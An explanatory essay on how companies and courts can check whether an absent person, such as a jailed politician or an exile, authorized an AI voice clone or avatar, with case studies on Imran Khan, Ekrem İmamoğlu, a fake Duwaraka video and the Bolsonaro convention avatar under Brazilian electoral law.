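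Someone could also have built a clone of Bolsonaro or saved a consent recording before his confinement, while he was free to take part. His lawyers say his sons had used his image in politics for years. D-ID customers can reuse a saved consent for later avatars, and Speechify's old clones remained after it changed its rules. Neither Souza nor The Next Web reports any sign that this happened with Bolsonaro.

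Such a clone could also result from a false acceptance by the software or from a support worker who found some paperwork convincing. Marques may also be right that Bolsonaro took part. Bolsonaro's lawyers denied it, but admitting it could have sent him back to prison, which makes their denial weaker evidence.

Neither report names the software that made the avatar, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. Company records might help, since Marques said that platforms keep records of what they generate and can share them with the TSE. Marques also said that HeyGen and ElevenLabs had recently signed an information-sharing agreement with the court. Marques is the only source for HeyGen's part, but ElevenLabs' part has better support because TeleSíntese's *TSE inclui OpenAI, Anthropic e ElevenLabs em programa de combate à desinformação* (2026) reports that the company joined the court's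 programme against disinformation on 16 July, together with OpenAI and Anthropic.

HeyGen deletes the face measurements it takes for verification, typically within minutes. A court might therefore learn from records which account made a video but be unable to use those measurements to repeat the original face comparison.

### Checks that could work without the person

If the leader had expected her arrest, she could have recorded a standing instruction while she was still free, with a clean sample of her voice, a spoken list of the uses she allows and the names of the people who may ask. The company would compare the volunteer's recordings with the stored sample to confirm that the same woman gave the permission, then check whether her list includes rally speeches. She could also have recorded a refusal, which would let the company turn the volunteer away without guessing what she wanted.

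Parts of this already exist. Microsoft accepts a consent statement from a file, and D-ID saves consents to the customer's account for future avatars generally. If the leader had recorded one for a fundraising video in January, her campaign office might be able to use it for something quite different in June. A standing instruction needs a list of permitted uses, which neither company's consent procedure includes. Even a good instruction can't show that she still agrees after six months in a cell, or that she approves a speech written after she gave the instruction.

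A digital signature would make the permission harder to forge. The leader keeps a secret key, a long number that only she should have, and publishes a matching public key. She writes that her party's press office may use her voice for election speeches until 31 December, and signs the text with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly those words. If the volunteer changes December to January, the check fails.

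Researchers have proposed something similar for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, suggests that an agent should carry credentials that identify the user, the agent and the authority the user has delegated, including its limits. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons. The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) also favours delegation over impersonation, so that records show an agent acting for a user instead of attributing the action to the user alone. A voice clone could work the same way, with a file that carries both the leader's signed permission and the volunteer's name.

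Systems of this kind rely on the user to cancel a permission that goes wrong. The leader can't log in from her cell, and whoever seized her phone may now have her secret key. A signature the police made with that key would still be valid. She could reduce the danger by giving two people she trusts the power to cancel the permission, and by having an independent service record the date she signed it, so that nobody could pass off a later permission as one from before her arrest. Software companies routinely use delegated credentials to control access to accounts, but the consent procedures at OpenAI, Speechify and D-ID require a recording and offer no way to submit such a credential.

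If she prepared nothing, the company can turn to people who have been in contact with her. Two of them are much better than one, but only if they learned of her agreement separately. If each would wrongly vouch for a false claim one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so one time in a hundred. If the lawyer told the sister and the sister told the company, the chance that both wrongly vouch for it is still one in ten.

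Requiring two attesters also excludes some genuine cases. If each attester is reachable and willing in 90% of genuine cases, again assuming independence, both are available in only 81%. English law has required two witnesses to a will since 1837, but those witnesses watch the person sign, whereas the leader's sister may not have seen her for months. None of the company checks described here uses two attesters.

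Some providers offer manual review, which is probably the most practical route for the volunteer currently. Tessl's *PVC Verification*, a copy of ElevenLabs developer documentation, describes how to request manual verification of a professional clone and attach supporting documents. HeyGen also lets people request human review of an automated rejection.

ElevenLabs, though, seems to have designed its review mainly for customers whose own voice failed to match. When everything looks correct, support staff clear the failed attempts so that the customer can try again, which wouldn't help the leader because she can't reach a microphone. ElevenLabs's guide to professional cloning also limits customers to their own voice "for now", so it isn't clear that a lawyer's letter could succeed.

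To review a request to voice an absent person, someone would have to call the lawyer, examine the permission and decide whether it covers the script. In the invented example, 100 of the 10,000 requests concerned absent people, so reviewing them at two hours each would take 200 hours. That's expensive compared with an automatic check, but a company could afford it by charging for reviews or limiting them to requests with some supporting evidence.

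Permission should expire, whichever evidence the company accepts. Speechify's consent phrases expire quickly, but the clone doesn't expire with them. HeyGen keeps the face data behind an avatar for as long as the avatar is active, except that it must destroy an Illinois resident's data within three years of the person's last interaction with the service. Illinois legislators wrote the rule to protect privacy, but it might also act as a crude expiry date for the avatar of someone who has died or gone to prison.

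A fixed expiry date suits people who can renew their permission. The leader can't, so an early date could silence her just when the prison stops her lawyer's visits. It would be better to limit her permission by event, for example to speeches in this election campaign, ending on polling day or her release, whichever comes first. After her release, the company can ask her to read the phrase herself.

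## Checking a message from a prisoner or an exile

When the absent person can't be recorded, permission has to reach the AI system through other people. The leader's permission comes through her lawyer, her party and the volunteer, any of whom could drop a point, embellish one or invent the whole message. The checker can't ask the leader what she wants, but can find out what each of these people did.

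### Six questions about the chain

- Who last had contact with her, and when? If the lawyer last saw her in April, the letter can't carry her views on something that happened in May.
- In what form did the message leave? She might have written the words out, dictated them, listed a few points or nodded at a suggestion.
- Who carried it? The checker needs a name, and a way to reach that person that doesn't go through the volunteer.
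- Who expanded or translated it? Five points on a sheet of paper don't fill a five-minute speech, so somebody supplied the rest.
- Who approved the final text? If only the lawyer did, the checker has learned what the lawyer thinks of it.
- Who can still reach her? If the lawyer has a visit on Thursday, the cheapest check is to wait until Thursday.

Failure to name the person who relays a message doesn't prove fraud. Geo News' *Imran Khan refuses to name who runs his social-media accounts* reports that cybercrime investigators put that question to Khan in Adiala Jail, Rawalpindi, in 2025. He refused to name anyone, saying, "If I tell, they will be kidnapped." The person relaying a message may have to stay anonymous in public, but a newspaper or a voice company could still learn the name in confidence.

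Khan's party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), has voiced him since 2023, so reporters have had time to ask most of these questions about him.

### Imran Khan's speech of December 2023

Imran Khan had been in jail for four months when his party, PTI, closed a five-hour online rally with a four-minute speech in his synthetic voice. According to the party's account in Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023), Khan sent a "shorthand script" through his lawyers, someone expanded it into his style of speaking, and a tool from ElevenLabs produced the voice. Genuine clips of Khan opened and closed the speech. At intervals a caption described it as the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes".

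Other accounts differ on how much of it he wrote. In Dawn's *PTI blazes a trail with novel use of artificial intelligence* (2023), Azhar Mashwani, who handled social media for Khan, spoke of a "written message" from the prison. TIME and an Associated Press report in Newsday credited the speech to Khan outright. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023) reports that the lawyers fleshed out the script, a detail missing from Dawn's version of the same agency story. Two months later, Logically Facts' *Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls* (2024) reported that the text was Khan's own and that, according to the party, his lawyers had approved it before the audio was made.

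These accounts are mostly consistent. Khan probably wrote something short, the lawyers carried it out of prison, somebody lengthened it, and the lawyers approved the result. Khan does not read the finished speech in any of them. The party's caption was more accurate than some of the press coverage, because "based on his notes" allows for other writers.

It's hard to tell how much Khan's writers added, because none of the reports reproduces his notes. A four-minute speech has about 500 words, so if Khan sent 400, the writers tidied them up, but if he sent 40, they wrote nearly all of it. The opening line praises "the social media team for this historic attempt". If that was in the notes, Khan knew about the clone beforehand and liked the idea, which would be good evidence of authorization. If it wasn't, the social media team added praise for itself to a speech delivered in his voice.

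Mashwani also told Dawn that the voice was a "60 to 65 per cent match" and that this had made people believe Khan actually delivered the speech. It is odd to boast about that after captioning the speech as AI. The figure also describes only the sound of the voice, and even a perfect match would not have shown whether the words were Khan's.

### The essay in The Economist

In January 2024 The Economist published an essay under Khan's name, predicting that the coming election would be a farce. It raised the same question of authorship as a cloned voice does. Murtaza Solangi, the caretaker information minister, called it a "ghost article", and the government complained to the magazine, according to JURIST's *Pakistan writes to The Economist over article by former PM Imran Khan* (2024). Solangi also argued that no such content had left the jail. Even if no document did, a visitor could have remembered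 the points and relayed them outside.

Four days after publication, reporters asked Khan about the column in the courtroom inside the prison. Dawn quoted him as saying, "I own the column published in an international journal." He first described his part as giving "verbal guidelines", then said he had "verbally dictated the article". According to another Dawn report, he added that AI had put his dictated points into words. The next day PTI said that Khan was the author and that nobody had used AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Imran's essay not AI-generated, clarifies PTI* (2024). People close to Khan had told Dawn something different, that visitors repeated what he had told them and someone at the magazine combined it into an article.

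Khan and his party can't both be right about the AI. He may not have known what happened to his points after they left the prison, and the party had an obvious reason to defend the essay against the "ghost" charge. The disagreement matters more for authorship than for authorization, because giving guidelines is very different from dictating, but Khan had accepted the essay as his in front of journalists who didn't work for him. He did so only after publication, when The Economist's posts about it already had more than 25 million views. If he had disowned it, most of those readers might never have heard.

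The best evidence about the voice clones comes from the same conversation. Khan told the reporters that his party would release a new speech the following week. When one asked whether it would be audio or video, he replied, "Today is an era of artificial intelligence," according to Geo News' *'Today is an era of AI'*. He seems to have known by then that PTI was voicing him, and he evidently didn't object, but he didn't approve any particular script with that remark.

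### A forged boycott and a victory speech

On the evening before Pakistan's election of 8 February 2024, a recording spread online in which Khan seemed to call off his party's campaign. The speaker began with "My fellow Pakistanis", as in the December speech, and complained about arrests and the loss of PTI's electoral symbol. He then said "we've decided to boycott the elections", as translated by Soch Fact Check (2024). PTI's official account denied it. Soch Fact Check couldn't test the clip and relied largely on that denial.

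Logically Facts had the clip tested. Tanmay Srivastava, an audio forensics expert, heard flat intonation, mechanical "s" sounds, and white noise that someone seemed to have added after making the voice. A team led by Mayank Vatsa at IIT Jodhpur, an Indian engineering institute, ran four detection models, and the results also pointed strongly to AI.

A good detector should also have flagged the December speech as synthetic, because that was AI too. Detection was useful against the boycott clip only because its makers presented it as a real recording from jail. If they had copied PTI's caption about Khan's notes, people would have learned nothing from a finding that the voice was synthetic.

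Other evidence was more useful. A month earlier, Khan had told the courtroom reporters that the election must go ahead regardless. One widely seen post of the clip attributed the boycott to fear of defeat, and an ally would be unlikely to announce it that way. The party's denial was also strong evidence, although strictly it showed only that PTI hadn't made the recording. The party might have issued the same denial if Khan had really changed his mind about the election and it disagreed with him.

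Forgers also impersonated people who might have confirmed a message. On the same night, a deepfake showed Naeem Haider Panjutha, Khan's spokesman on legal affairs, telling supporters not to vote, according to Samaa TV. A checker who receives a video of the lawyer confirming the leader's permission should still call the lawyer.

Within two days of the vote, Khan's authorized clone declared victory in a video that lasted about a minute and carried an AI disclaimer. The New York Times' *Imran Khan's 'Victory Speech' From Jail Shows A.I.'s Peril and Promise* (2024) reported the party's claim that such speeches came from notes Khan had passed to his lawyers. Sloan (2024), in *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now*, mentioned both notes and written scripts.

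The timing is a problem for this account. The speech rejected a claim of victory by Khan's rival, Nawaz Sharif. Either a message left the prison very soon after that claim, or somebody else wrote the passage. Neither report identifies a visit in those two days. Khan could have sent general notes beforehand for use if his party did well, and most leaders would expect their staff to answer a rival. But in that case, the clone spoke for Khan about a claim he may not yet have heard.

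### Khan's messages in 2026

By 2026 Khan had far less contact with anyone outside. In an open letter of 16 November to three chief justices, he asked for medical treatment and described almost total isolation since December 2025. Mahmood (2026), in *'I may not return alive'*, lists the dates the letter gives for Khan's meetings with his lawyers that year: 10 February, 8 April, 2 November and 11 November. If someone had offered a voice company a new Khan speech in August, carried by a lawyer, those dates alone would have been a reason to stop, because no lawyer had seen him for four months.

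Claims about access also need checking. On 2 December the party's chairman said meetings with Khan had been halted for 411 days, according to The Express Tribune's *PTI chief rejects 'secret deal' rumours* (2026). He presumably meant another kind of meeting, since the lawyers had been there three weeks earlier.

The November letter involved no clone, but its chain of transmission is the best documented of Khan's messages. His lawyer, Salman Safdar, published it on his own X account and said he had composed it "faithfully and solely" from instructions and notes that Khan gave him on 11 November, according to The New Indian Express' *'May not return alive'* (2026). Two days later Safdar went further, saying that he had written down every word and sentence as Khan spoke and that a second lawyer, Sardar Latif Khosa, had taken his own notes, according to The Express Tribune's *Imran Khan's letter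 based on his exact words, not my recollection* (2026).

A checker should ask Safdar whether he took dictation or composed the letter from instructions. The two accounts also differ on the length of the meeting, which was three hours in the first and about an hour and five minutes in the second, perhaps because the lawyers also saw Khan's wife, Bushra Bibi, that day. Even so, the letter has a named carrier, a date and a second note-taker, and a barrister would risk his career by inventing a letter to three chief justices.

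The handling of Khan's other remarks is a warning. Salman Akram Raja, PTI's secretary general, went on television to relay what Safdar had told him. In Pakistan Link's *Imran's Message from Jail* (2026), Raja describes Khan's "fundamental message" as sticking to the party's ideology, and adds that Khan gave him instructions about reorganising the party. Raja wasn't in the room, and he admitted that a faction in the party was unhappy with him, so he had something to gain from those instructions. He also acknowledged that Khosa's statements after the meeting had "compelled Safdar to clarify matters" within a day of the message leaving the prison.

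Supporters also circulated a picture of Khan talking to Safdar and Khosa in the jail that day. The meeting was real but the picture was AI-generated, according to iVerify Pakistan's fact-check in The Express Tribune, *Viral visuals of Imran Khan meeting his lawyers in Adiala jail* (2026). A provincial law minister shared a video version that got over 614,000 views on TikTok. One detector gave unreliable results, rating the image 99% likely to be a deepfake but only 1.2% AI-generated. The better evidence was a signal from SynthID, an invisible watermark, indicating that someone had probably made or edited the image with OpenAI's tools. A volunteer might offer a checker a picture like this to show that the lawyer had been inside the jail.

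Suppose PTI now wanted a clone to read the November letter aloud. It would have good evidence that the words were Khan's, but its evidence that he had agreed to the use of his voice would be a remark he made to reporters almost three years ago.

### Ekrem İmamoğlu's AI messages

Turkish police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul, in March 2025 on corruption charges. On 23 March, the day he was jailed, the Republican People's Party (CHP) announced him as its presidential candidate. Six days later, the CHP held a large rally in the city's Maltepe district and played a speech in his synthetic voice. The crowd heard, "They may try to stop me, but I trust in you," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *CHP holds massive rally in Istanbul*. Proto Thema's *Crowd for Imamoglu in Istanbul* quotes a longer passage, in which the voice cries out from his "dark cell". Neither report explains who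 wrote the speech or whether İmamoğlu had seen it.

Almost none of the six questions can be answered for this chain, but the rally supplied some evidence of authorization. The party's Istanbul chairman read out a separate letter that İmamoğlu had written in Silivri Prison, so listeners could compare the clone's speech with words that had come by another route. İmamoğlu's wife and mother also spoke, and the CHP would have been reckless to invent a speech in front of them. But if they had disliked some of the wording, they would have been unlikely to denounce their own side from the stage.

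Checking whether a message came from İmamoğlu became harder that spring. In May, party officials complained that the Justice Ministry had not answered their requests to visit him for two weeks, and the party leader, Özgür Özel, confirmed that the authorities were refusing visits. A court had also blocked İmamoğlu's X account inside Türkiye, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *CHP leader slams ban on İmamoğlu prison visits*, so voters there lost the obvious place to check.

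In July 2026 another AI video appeared, aimed at young voters. Nazli (2026), in *BEYOND THE BOSPORUS*, reports its contents as İmamoğlu's own words without describing how they got out of the prison. In the video he complains that the court has given him barely three minutes to answer each charge. That is about right, since a session of seven to eight hours divided by 143 charges leaves roughly three minutes for each, before subtracting time for his lawyers and cross-examination. He also mentions a NATO summit held the week before, so someone wrote the text within days of the video's release.

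Details like these are weaker proof than they seem, because İmamoğlu's lawyers knew the court's timetable and anyone who followed the news knew about the summit. The trial is a better safeguard because, if he gets to speak at a hearing, he can disown a false message in front of judges, reporters and some of his 400 or so co-defendants.

In January 2024, before local elections, someone tried to hurt İmamoğlu with a doctored campaign video in which a clone of his voice boasted that his administration had "hijacked" more metro projects than any other. Duvar English's *AI-generated voiceover in fake campaign video targets Istanbul Mayor İmamoğlu* (2024) reports that his spokesman promptly called it a forgery and blamed the governing party. İmamoğlu was free then and could have answered for himself. Now that he is in prison, he would have to wait for a visitor before he could respond to such a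 clip.

Listeners can't tell the hostile clip from the rally speech by ear, since both copy the same man's voice. They can check where a message first appeared, whether the same content came by a second route, whether the person later accepted or disowned it in front of strangers, and whether it fits what he has said before. The last test caught both the boycott and the metro boast, but it would also accept anything a competent party speechwriter wrote and reject a real message from a prisoner who has changed his mind. If a message is surprising, someone should call the lawyer again before rejecting it.

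### The woman presented as Duwaraka

Khan and İmamoğlu are at least known to be alive and in a particular prison. On 27 November 2023, the day Tamil groups commemorate dead Tamil Tiger fighters, an online broadcast showed a middle-aged woman introduced as Duwaraka, the daughter of Velupillai Prabhakaran. Prabhakaran led the Tigers, a separatist force, until the Sri Lankan army defeated them in 2009. The woman urged Tamils around the world to continue the political struggle, but Duwaraka had reportedly died in the last days of the war, aged 23.

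The BBC reported in 2024 that Muralikrishnan Chinnadurai, a fact-checker in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, noticed glitches in the picture and concluded that the woman was AI-generated. A nephew of Prabhakaran who lives in Denmark publicly insisted that his cousin Duwaraka was dead and that the woman was an impostor. According to the BBC, nobody had ever found Duwaraka's body, so people could still hope she was alive.

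More care over notes and couriers would not have helped here, because the mistake was about who the messages came from. A live consent check might not have helped either, because an actress who had supplied the training footage would have matched it. The checker needs to confirm the person's identity against something from before the disappearance, such as an old recording or the memory of a relative, who can ask about things that were never published.

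Unlike a prisoner, an exile can usually get to a phone. The checker should arrange a live call, using a number the requester didn't supply, and have someone who knew the exile join it. Some exiles are hiding from a government that traces calls, so a refusal isn't conclusive. But a requester who wants to voice an exile and can't arrange even one conversation has more to explain than the leader's volunteer does.

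### Which proofs are worth most

The table ranks six kinds of proof by how well each shows whether the leader agreed to this use of her voice. The order is a judgement, and it assumes the checker has confirmed where each item came from.

| Proof | What it shows | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in open court | She said it in front of people who don't work for her party | Very hard to forge, but guards and prosecutors are listening, and reporters may paraphrase |
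| Lawyer's first-hand statement | A named professional saw her on a known date and can answer questions | Someone can fake the letterhead or the lawyer; a real lawyer may serve the party or fear arrest |
| Signed letter from her | These words were on a page with her signature | Someone can copy a signature, or stand over her while she signs |
| Relative's word, from their own contact | A person who knows her well heard it from her | The relative may want something, be under threat or misremember |
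| Official account | Whoever controls the account published it | Police or hackers can take it over; its managers can go beyond their instructions |
| Power of attorney | She appointed this person to handle certain business | Hard to forge if a notary can confirm it, but she may have signed under pressure |

The power of attorney ranks last even though it may be one of the hardest to forge. It shows that the leader trusted someone with her flat or her court case, but usually not that she authorized anyone to use her voice. One that expressly covered synthetic speeches would rank near the top.

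The lawyer ranks above the signed letter because a checker can question a lawyer. If the question were whether the client approved the exact words, a signed letter containing them would rank first. Having both the letter and a lawyer who watched the client sign it is better than having either alone.

Khan's remarks in the jail courtroom belong near the top row, although he was chatting to reporters rather than testifying. His X account shows why official accounts rank low. Dawn's *State minister says probe underway into who operates Imran Khan's X account* reports that he has no internet access in prison and that someone else operates the account. Khan told investigators that he had no special courier and that whoever visited him passed his messages to the social media team. But Geo News' *Imran Khan 'owns all three troubling' PTI social media accounts* reports that an official inquiry found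 that people abroad ran the accounts on instructions relayed through his sister Aleema. In both versions, his messages pass through at least two people before they are posted.

Any of these proofs can also be the product of coercion, and asking a prisoner to confirm a message may put her in danger.

### Combining the evidence

A checker with several pieces of evidence can combine them using odds, meaning the chance that the permission is real divided by the chance that it isn't. Each piece multiplies the odds by how much likelier it is to turn up if the permission is real than if it is false:

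new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if real ÷ chance of this evidence if false)

All the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose the checker starts at odds of 1 to 1 that the volunteer is telling the truth about having permission. The lawyer's letter appears in 60% of cases where the permission is real and 10% where it is false, so it is six times as likely to appear if the permission is real. The letter therefore raises the odds to 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that the permission is real.

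The leader's sister then reports that she visited the prison and heard the leader agree. If she is four times as likely to report this when the permission is real as when it isn't, the odds rise to 24 to 1, or 96%. But if she is only repeating what the lawyer said, the probability stays at 86%.

If voicing an unauthorized message would do nine times as much harm as voicing an authorized one would do good, the volunteer needs to be more than 90% sure that the prisoner authorized it. Confirmation from a sister who visited the prisoner is enough to reach that level, but not from one who only repeats what the lawyer said. If the harm would be ninety-nine times the good, the volunteer needs to be more than 99% sure, and even the visiting sister's confirmation isn't enough.

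Raja's television interview is like the second sister's report, since he was repeating Safdar. Khosa's notes are partly independent of Safdar's account. He heard Khan himself, so he could catch Safdar's mistakes, but both lawyers attended the same meeting and Khosa is a PTI member of parliament. If his notes were twice as likely to agree with a real message as with a false one, they would raise the probability that the message is real from 86% to 92%.

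The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If the checker had assumed that only one such request in ten was genuine, the same letter would have raised the probability to 40%, and the independent sister would have raised it to 73%. Nobody has measured how often requests like the volunteer's are genuine, so a checker should try more than one starting probability and see whether the decision changes.

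A missing letter is also evidence, but its strength depends on how much the prison lets out. With the figures above, no letter arrives in 40% of cases where the permission is real and 90% of cases where it is false, so a missing letter lowers the probability that a volunteer's permission is real from 50% to 31%. Now suppose the prison lets almost nothing out, and a letter arrives in only 6% of real cases and 1% of false ones. A letter would still be six times as likely if the permission were real, and would still raise the probability from 50% to 86%, but a missing letter would lower it only to 49%.

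## When the person cannot safely say yes: the Bolsonaro avatar

An absent person's own answer about whether they agreed is less reliable when one answer could get them punished. In July 2026, Jair Bolsonaro's lawyers answered Brazil's Supreme Court within days, but their answer settled very little because a judge had already warned that one of the two possible answers could send him back to a closed prison.

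### Forty-six seconds in São Paulo

Bolsonaro, who lost the presidency to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in 2022, is serving a 27-year sentence for plotting a coup. By July 2026 he was serving it at home for humanitarian reasons, and a court order barred him from using social media, even through other people. His son Flávio, a senator, was preparing to run against Lula.

Flávio published a letter from his father. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who oversees Bolsonaro's sentence at the Supreme Court, then found that Bolsonaro had broken the terms of his house arrest. On 17 July Moraes banned the release of political or electoral statements "including by third parties", in any medium. The quotation comes from PT (2026), a complaint that Lula's Workers' Party filed nine days later. Bolsonaro also lost his visits, and Flávio could not see him for 90 days.

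On 25 July the Liberal Party confirmed Flávio as its candidate at a convention in a São Paulo stadium. The host promised him three surprises, and an avatar of his father appeared on the big screen. It said, "What you see here is not me," and explained that AI had simulated the image and voice. Then it complained of being "imprisoned and silenced", asked the crowd to welcome "the person I chose to replace me", and ended by calling Flávio the country's future president. The video lasted 46 seconds, according to The Next Web. The party and Flávio streamed the convention live on YouTube.

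Any speechwriter could have written the complaint about prison, but "the person I chose" describes a decision that only Bolsonaro could have made. The disclaimer gave the crowd no way to tell whether he had agreed to those words.

### A question with no safe answer

Moraes gave Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to state whether their client had authorized the use of his image and voice. Mac Cord and Souza point out in *Vídeo de IA: Moraes quer explicação* (2026) that either answer would do damage. If Bolsonaro had agreed, Moraes wrote, that would be a "new and serious" breach, days after the last one, and could end his house arrest. If he hadn't, then Flávio and the party had themselves disobeyed the court, and the video could be the kind of deepfake that electoral law forbids, because it tied Bolsonaro to a candidate without his express authorization.

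The lawyers answered that Bolsonaro had not authorized the video and, without visitors, could not have done so. Mac Cord (2026), in *Ex-presidente não autorizou vídeo, diz defesa*, reports that they also described the sons' political use of his image as "notorious and continuous" since his presidency. They said he had never opposed it because of the natural trust between a father and his sons. The denial protected Bolsonaro, and the other statements defended Flávio about as far as the lawyers could without saying that his father had authorized the video.

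The denial is weak evidence of what Bolsonaro wanted, because the possible penalties made it predictable. On 28 July, Brito and Magalhaes of Reuters reported law professor Ivar Hartmann's view that Bolsonaro was unlikely to face penalties because he could argue that he had neither recorded nor authorized the message.

Some invented figures show how little a denial from Bolsonaro's lawyers changes the probability that he agreed. Suppose there was a 50% chance that he had agreed beforehand. Because saying yes would be risky for him, suppose also that his lawyers would deny it in 95% of cases where he had agreed and 99% of cases where he hadn't. Their denial then lowers the probability that he agreed from 50% to 49%.

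A yes would have been harder to interpret. People rarely admit to something that could put them in prison, and with the same figures a yes would be five times as likely if he had agreed as if he hadn't, which raises the probability that he had agreed to 83%. But a no exposed his son, so Bolsonaro might have falsely said yes to protect him. If the chance of a yes when he hadn't agreed were 4% instead of 1%, a yes would raise the probability only to 56%. A yes also wouldn't show when he agreed, since he could have decided to stand by the video after hearing how the crowd reacted.

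The lawyers' argument that he could not have agreed is also weaker than it sounds. The suspension of visits explains why nobody asked him in the week before the convention, but he could have agreed to an avatar before 17 July. And either the lawyers consulted him before they replied, which means someone could still reach him, or the denial was their own inference.

The best evidence that Bolsonaro hadn't approved the speech came from outside the court case. According to Brito and Magalhaes, the newspaper O Globo reported that nobody had told him about the video in advance, and that the campaign had concluded that disclosing the use of AI was legally sufficient. The report isn't conclusive, because the campaign had a reason to protect him. But it explains why the campaign might not have asked him. If its lawyers thought a label was enough, asking would have added a risk for him without helping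 the campaign.

Jair Bolsonaro may still have been delighted with the avatar. The letter that Flávio published is some evidence that his father wanted to reach voters through him. A checker has to treat that wish, permission for an avatar, and approval of its script as three separate things.

### A ban with no exception for permission

Brazil's main rule on synthetic media in campaigns is article 9-C of Resolution 23.610/2019, the electoral advertising code of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE). TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) added the current deepfake ban, which covers synthetic audio or video that helps or harms a candidacy by creating, replacing or altering the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. The ban applies "even with authorization", a point Correio Braziliense (2026) highlighted in a law supplement after the convention.

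Moraes had therefore made much depend on whether Bolsonaro consented, although under article 9-C consent would not make a forbidden deepfake legal. Bolsonaro would have risked being sent to a closed prison to give his son a defence that the text of the rule doesn't offer.

A candidate whose campaign breaks the ban can lose their registration, or their office if they have already won. In training slides, TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso, advises judges to treat that penalty as possible rather than automatic.

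In a separate opinion in the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques, one of the court's seven members, explained why permission might not matter. He argued that inventing speech for someone is unlawful in itself, even if it flatters a candidate and even if nobody proves that it could mislead voters. In his view, voters should decide based on what people really said.

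This rule protects voters and spares judges from investigating what happened in a prison visiting room. But it treats very different messages alike. If the jailed leader wrote every line of a speech and a clone read it word for word, the recording would be as false under this rule as one her enemies made up. The rule suits a country where prisoners can get a written statement published, which Bolsonaro couldn't do because the order of 17 July covered letters too.

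The resolution covers conversation separately in Article 9-B, which lets campaigns use chatbots and avatars if they disclose them, but prohibits any simulated dialogue with a candidate "or another real person". TRE-MT's slides add that users must understand that the replies come from automatic commands. The ban on simulated dialogue probably didn't apply to the convention avatar, which gave a monologue, but it would prohibit a party from offering voters a chatbot that speaks as Bolsonaro. A stricter rule for conversation seems sensible, since nobody can approve the replies in advance.

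The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755*, from March 2026, also bars anyone from publishing new synthetic content with the image or voice of a candidate or public figure from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even with a label. AI providers may not recommend candidates or express electoral preferences, even when a user asks. A chatbot speaking as Bolsonaro that told a user to vote for Flávio would probably break this rule as well as the one on simulated dialogue.

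The code is still hard to apply because one article allows labelled synthetic content and the next bans deepfakes. Coura, Liz and Gomes argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that this treats similar cases inconsistently, since generative AI can now create from scratch what deepfake makers used to produce by altering an existing video.

### The electoral court's decision

On 1 September the TSE voted 4 to 3 not to fine Flávio. Its president, Kássio Nunes Marques, wrote the leading opinion, joined by André Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira. They held that the deepfake ban applies only to electoral advertising. In their view, a convention takes place before the official campaign and addresses party members, and the avatar hadn't explicitly asked for votes. According to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026), they also found that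 streaming the event online didn't automatically make it advertising. Abrão's *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (2026) quotes Nunes Marques as saying that the use of AI alone didn't show an intent to get around electoral law.

Azevedo Marques, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva and Estela Aranha dissented. They argued that even if the video was lawful inside the hall, it stopped being lawful when it was streamed live on social media, according to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026).

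The dissenters seem to have the stronger argument. A party that puts its convention on YouTube, with a former president on the big screen, hopes that people outside the party will watch. Article 3-C of the same resolution also extends the rules in 9-B and 9-C to political content published outside the campaign period. It does so only as far as those rules are applicable, which gives the majority a limited counterargument.

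The court defined a deepfake for future cases in a separate 5 to 2 vote. A deepfake must be realistic synthetic content that invents, copies or changes a person's appearance, voice or words. The person may be alive, dead or fictional, according to AP's *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes* (2026). Terra describes the required realism as enough to confuse a voter. The definition excludes stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures.

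The realism test narrowed the law. In May the court had upheld a fine against a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza whose video made Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appear to endorse him. TSE (2026) calls the ban "objective" in that case, and Moraes had quoted the decision to support the point that nobody needs to show that voters could be misled. Villas Bôas Cueva, who wrote the decision, voted against the new definition because he thought an electoral purpose was enough, even if the imitation was crude. Azevedo Marques thought the existing text banned deepfakes broadly.

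The new definition doesn't mention consent, and the majority didn't rely on consent when it spared Flávio. The court decided the case without needing to know whether Bolsonaro had consented, a dangerous question that his lawyers had to answer in another court.

### Before asking the prisoner

Suppose a judge has barred the jailed leader from addressing the public, and the voice company emails her lawyer for written confirmation that she authorizes Saturday's speech. The company means well, but it is asking the lawyer either to refuse a speech the leader may want or to create the evidence a prosecutor needs to show that she violated the order.

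Before asking for consent, a checker should therefore work out how each answer could harm the person. It shouldn't ask if the answer can't change its decision. A company that followed article 9-C would have to decline a realistic Bolsonaro endorsement in a campaign advertisement whether or not he agreed, so asking for his consent would have endangered him for nothing. The same applies to a company whose own policy bans political campaigning. It can tell the volunteer so on the first day, without anyone contacting Bolsonaro in prison.

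If the answer does matter, the lawyer is usually the safest route, because many countries protect what clients tell their lawyers. The company should speak to the lawyer in person or by a secure call, describe the proposed speech, and say that it will go ahead only if the lawyer calls back by Thursday. If the lawyer doesn't call, the company should decline and not follow up. That way, a lawyer who thinks the question is too dangerous doesn't have to ask her, and she never has to refuse her own party in writing. The company will miss some genuine permissions because lawyers are busy and visits get cancelled, but that is reasonable when she could face years in prison if someone discovered she had said yes.

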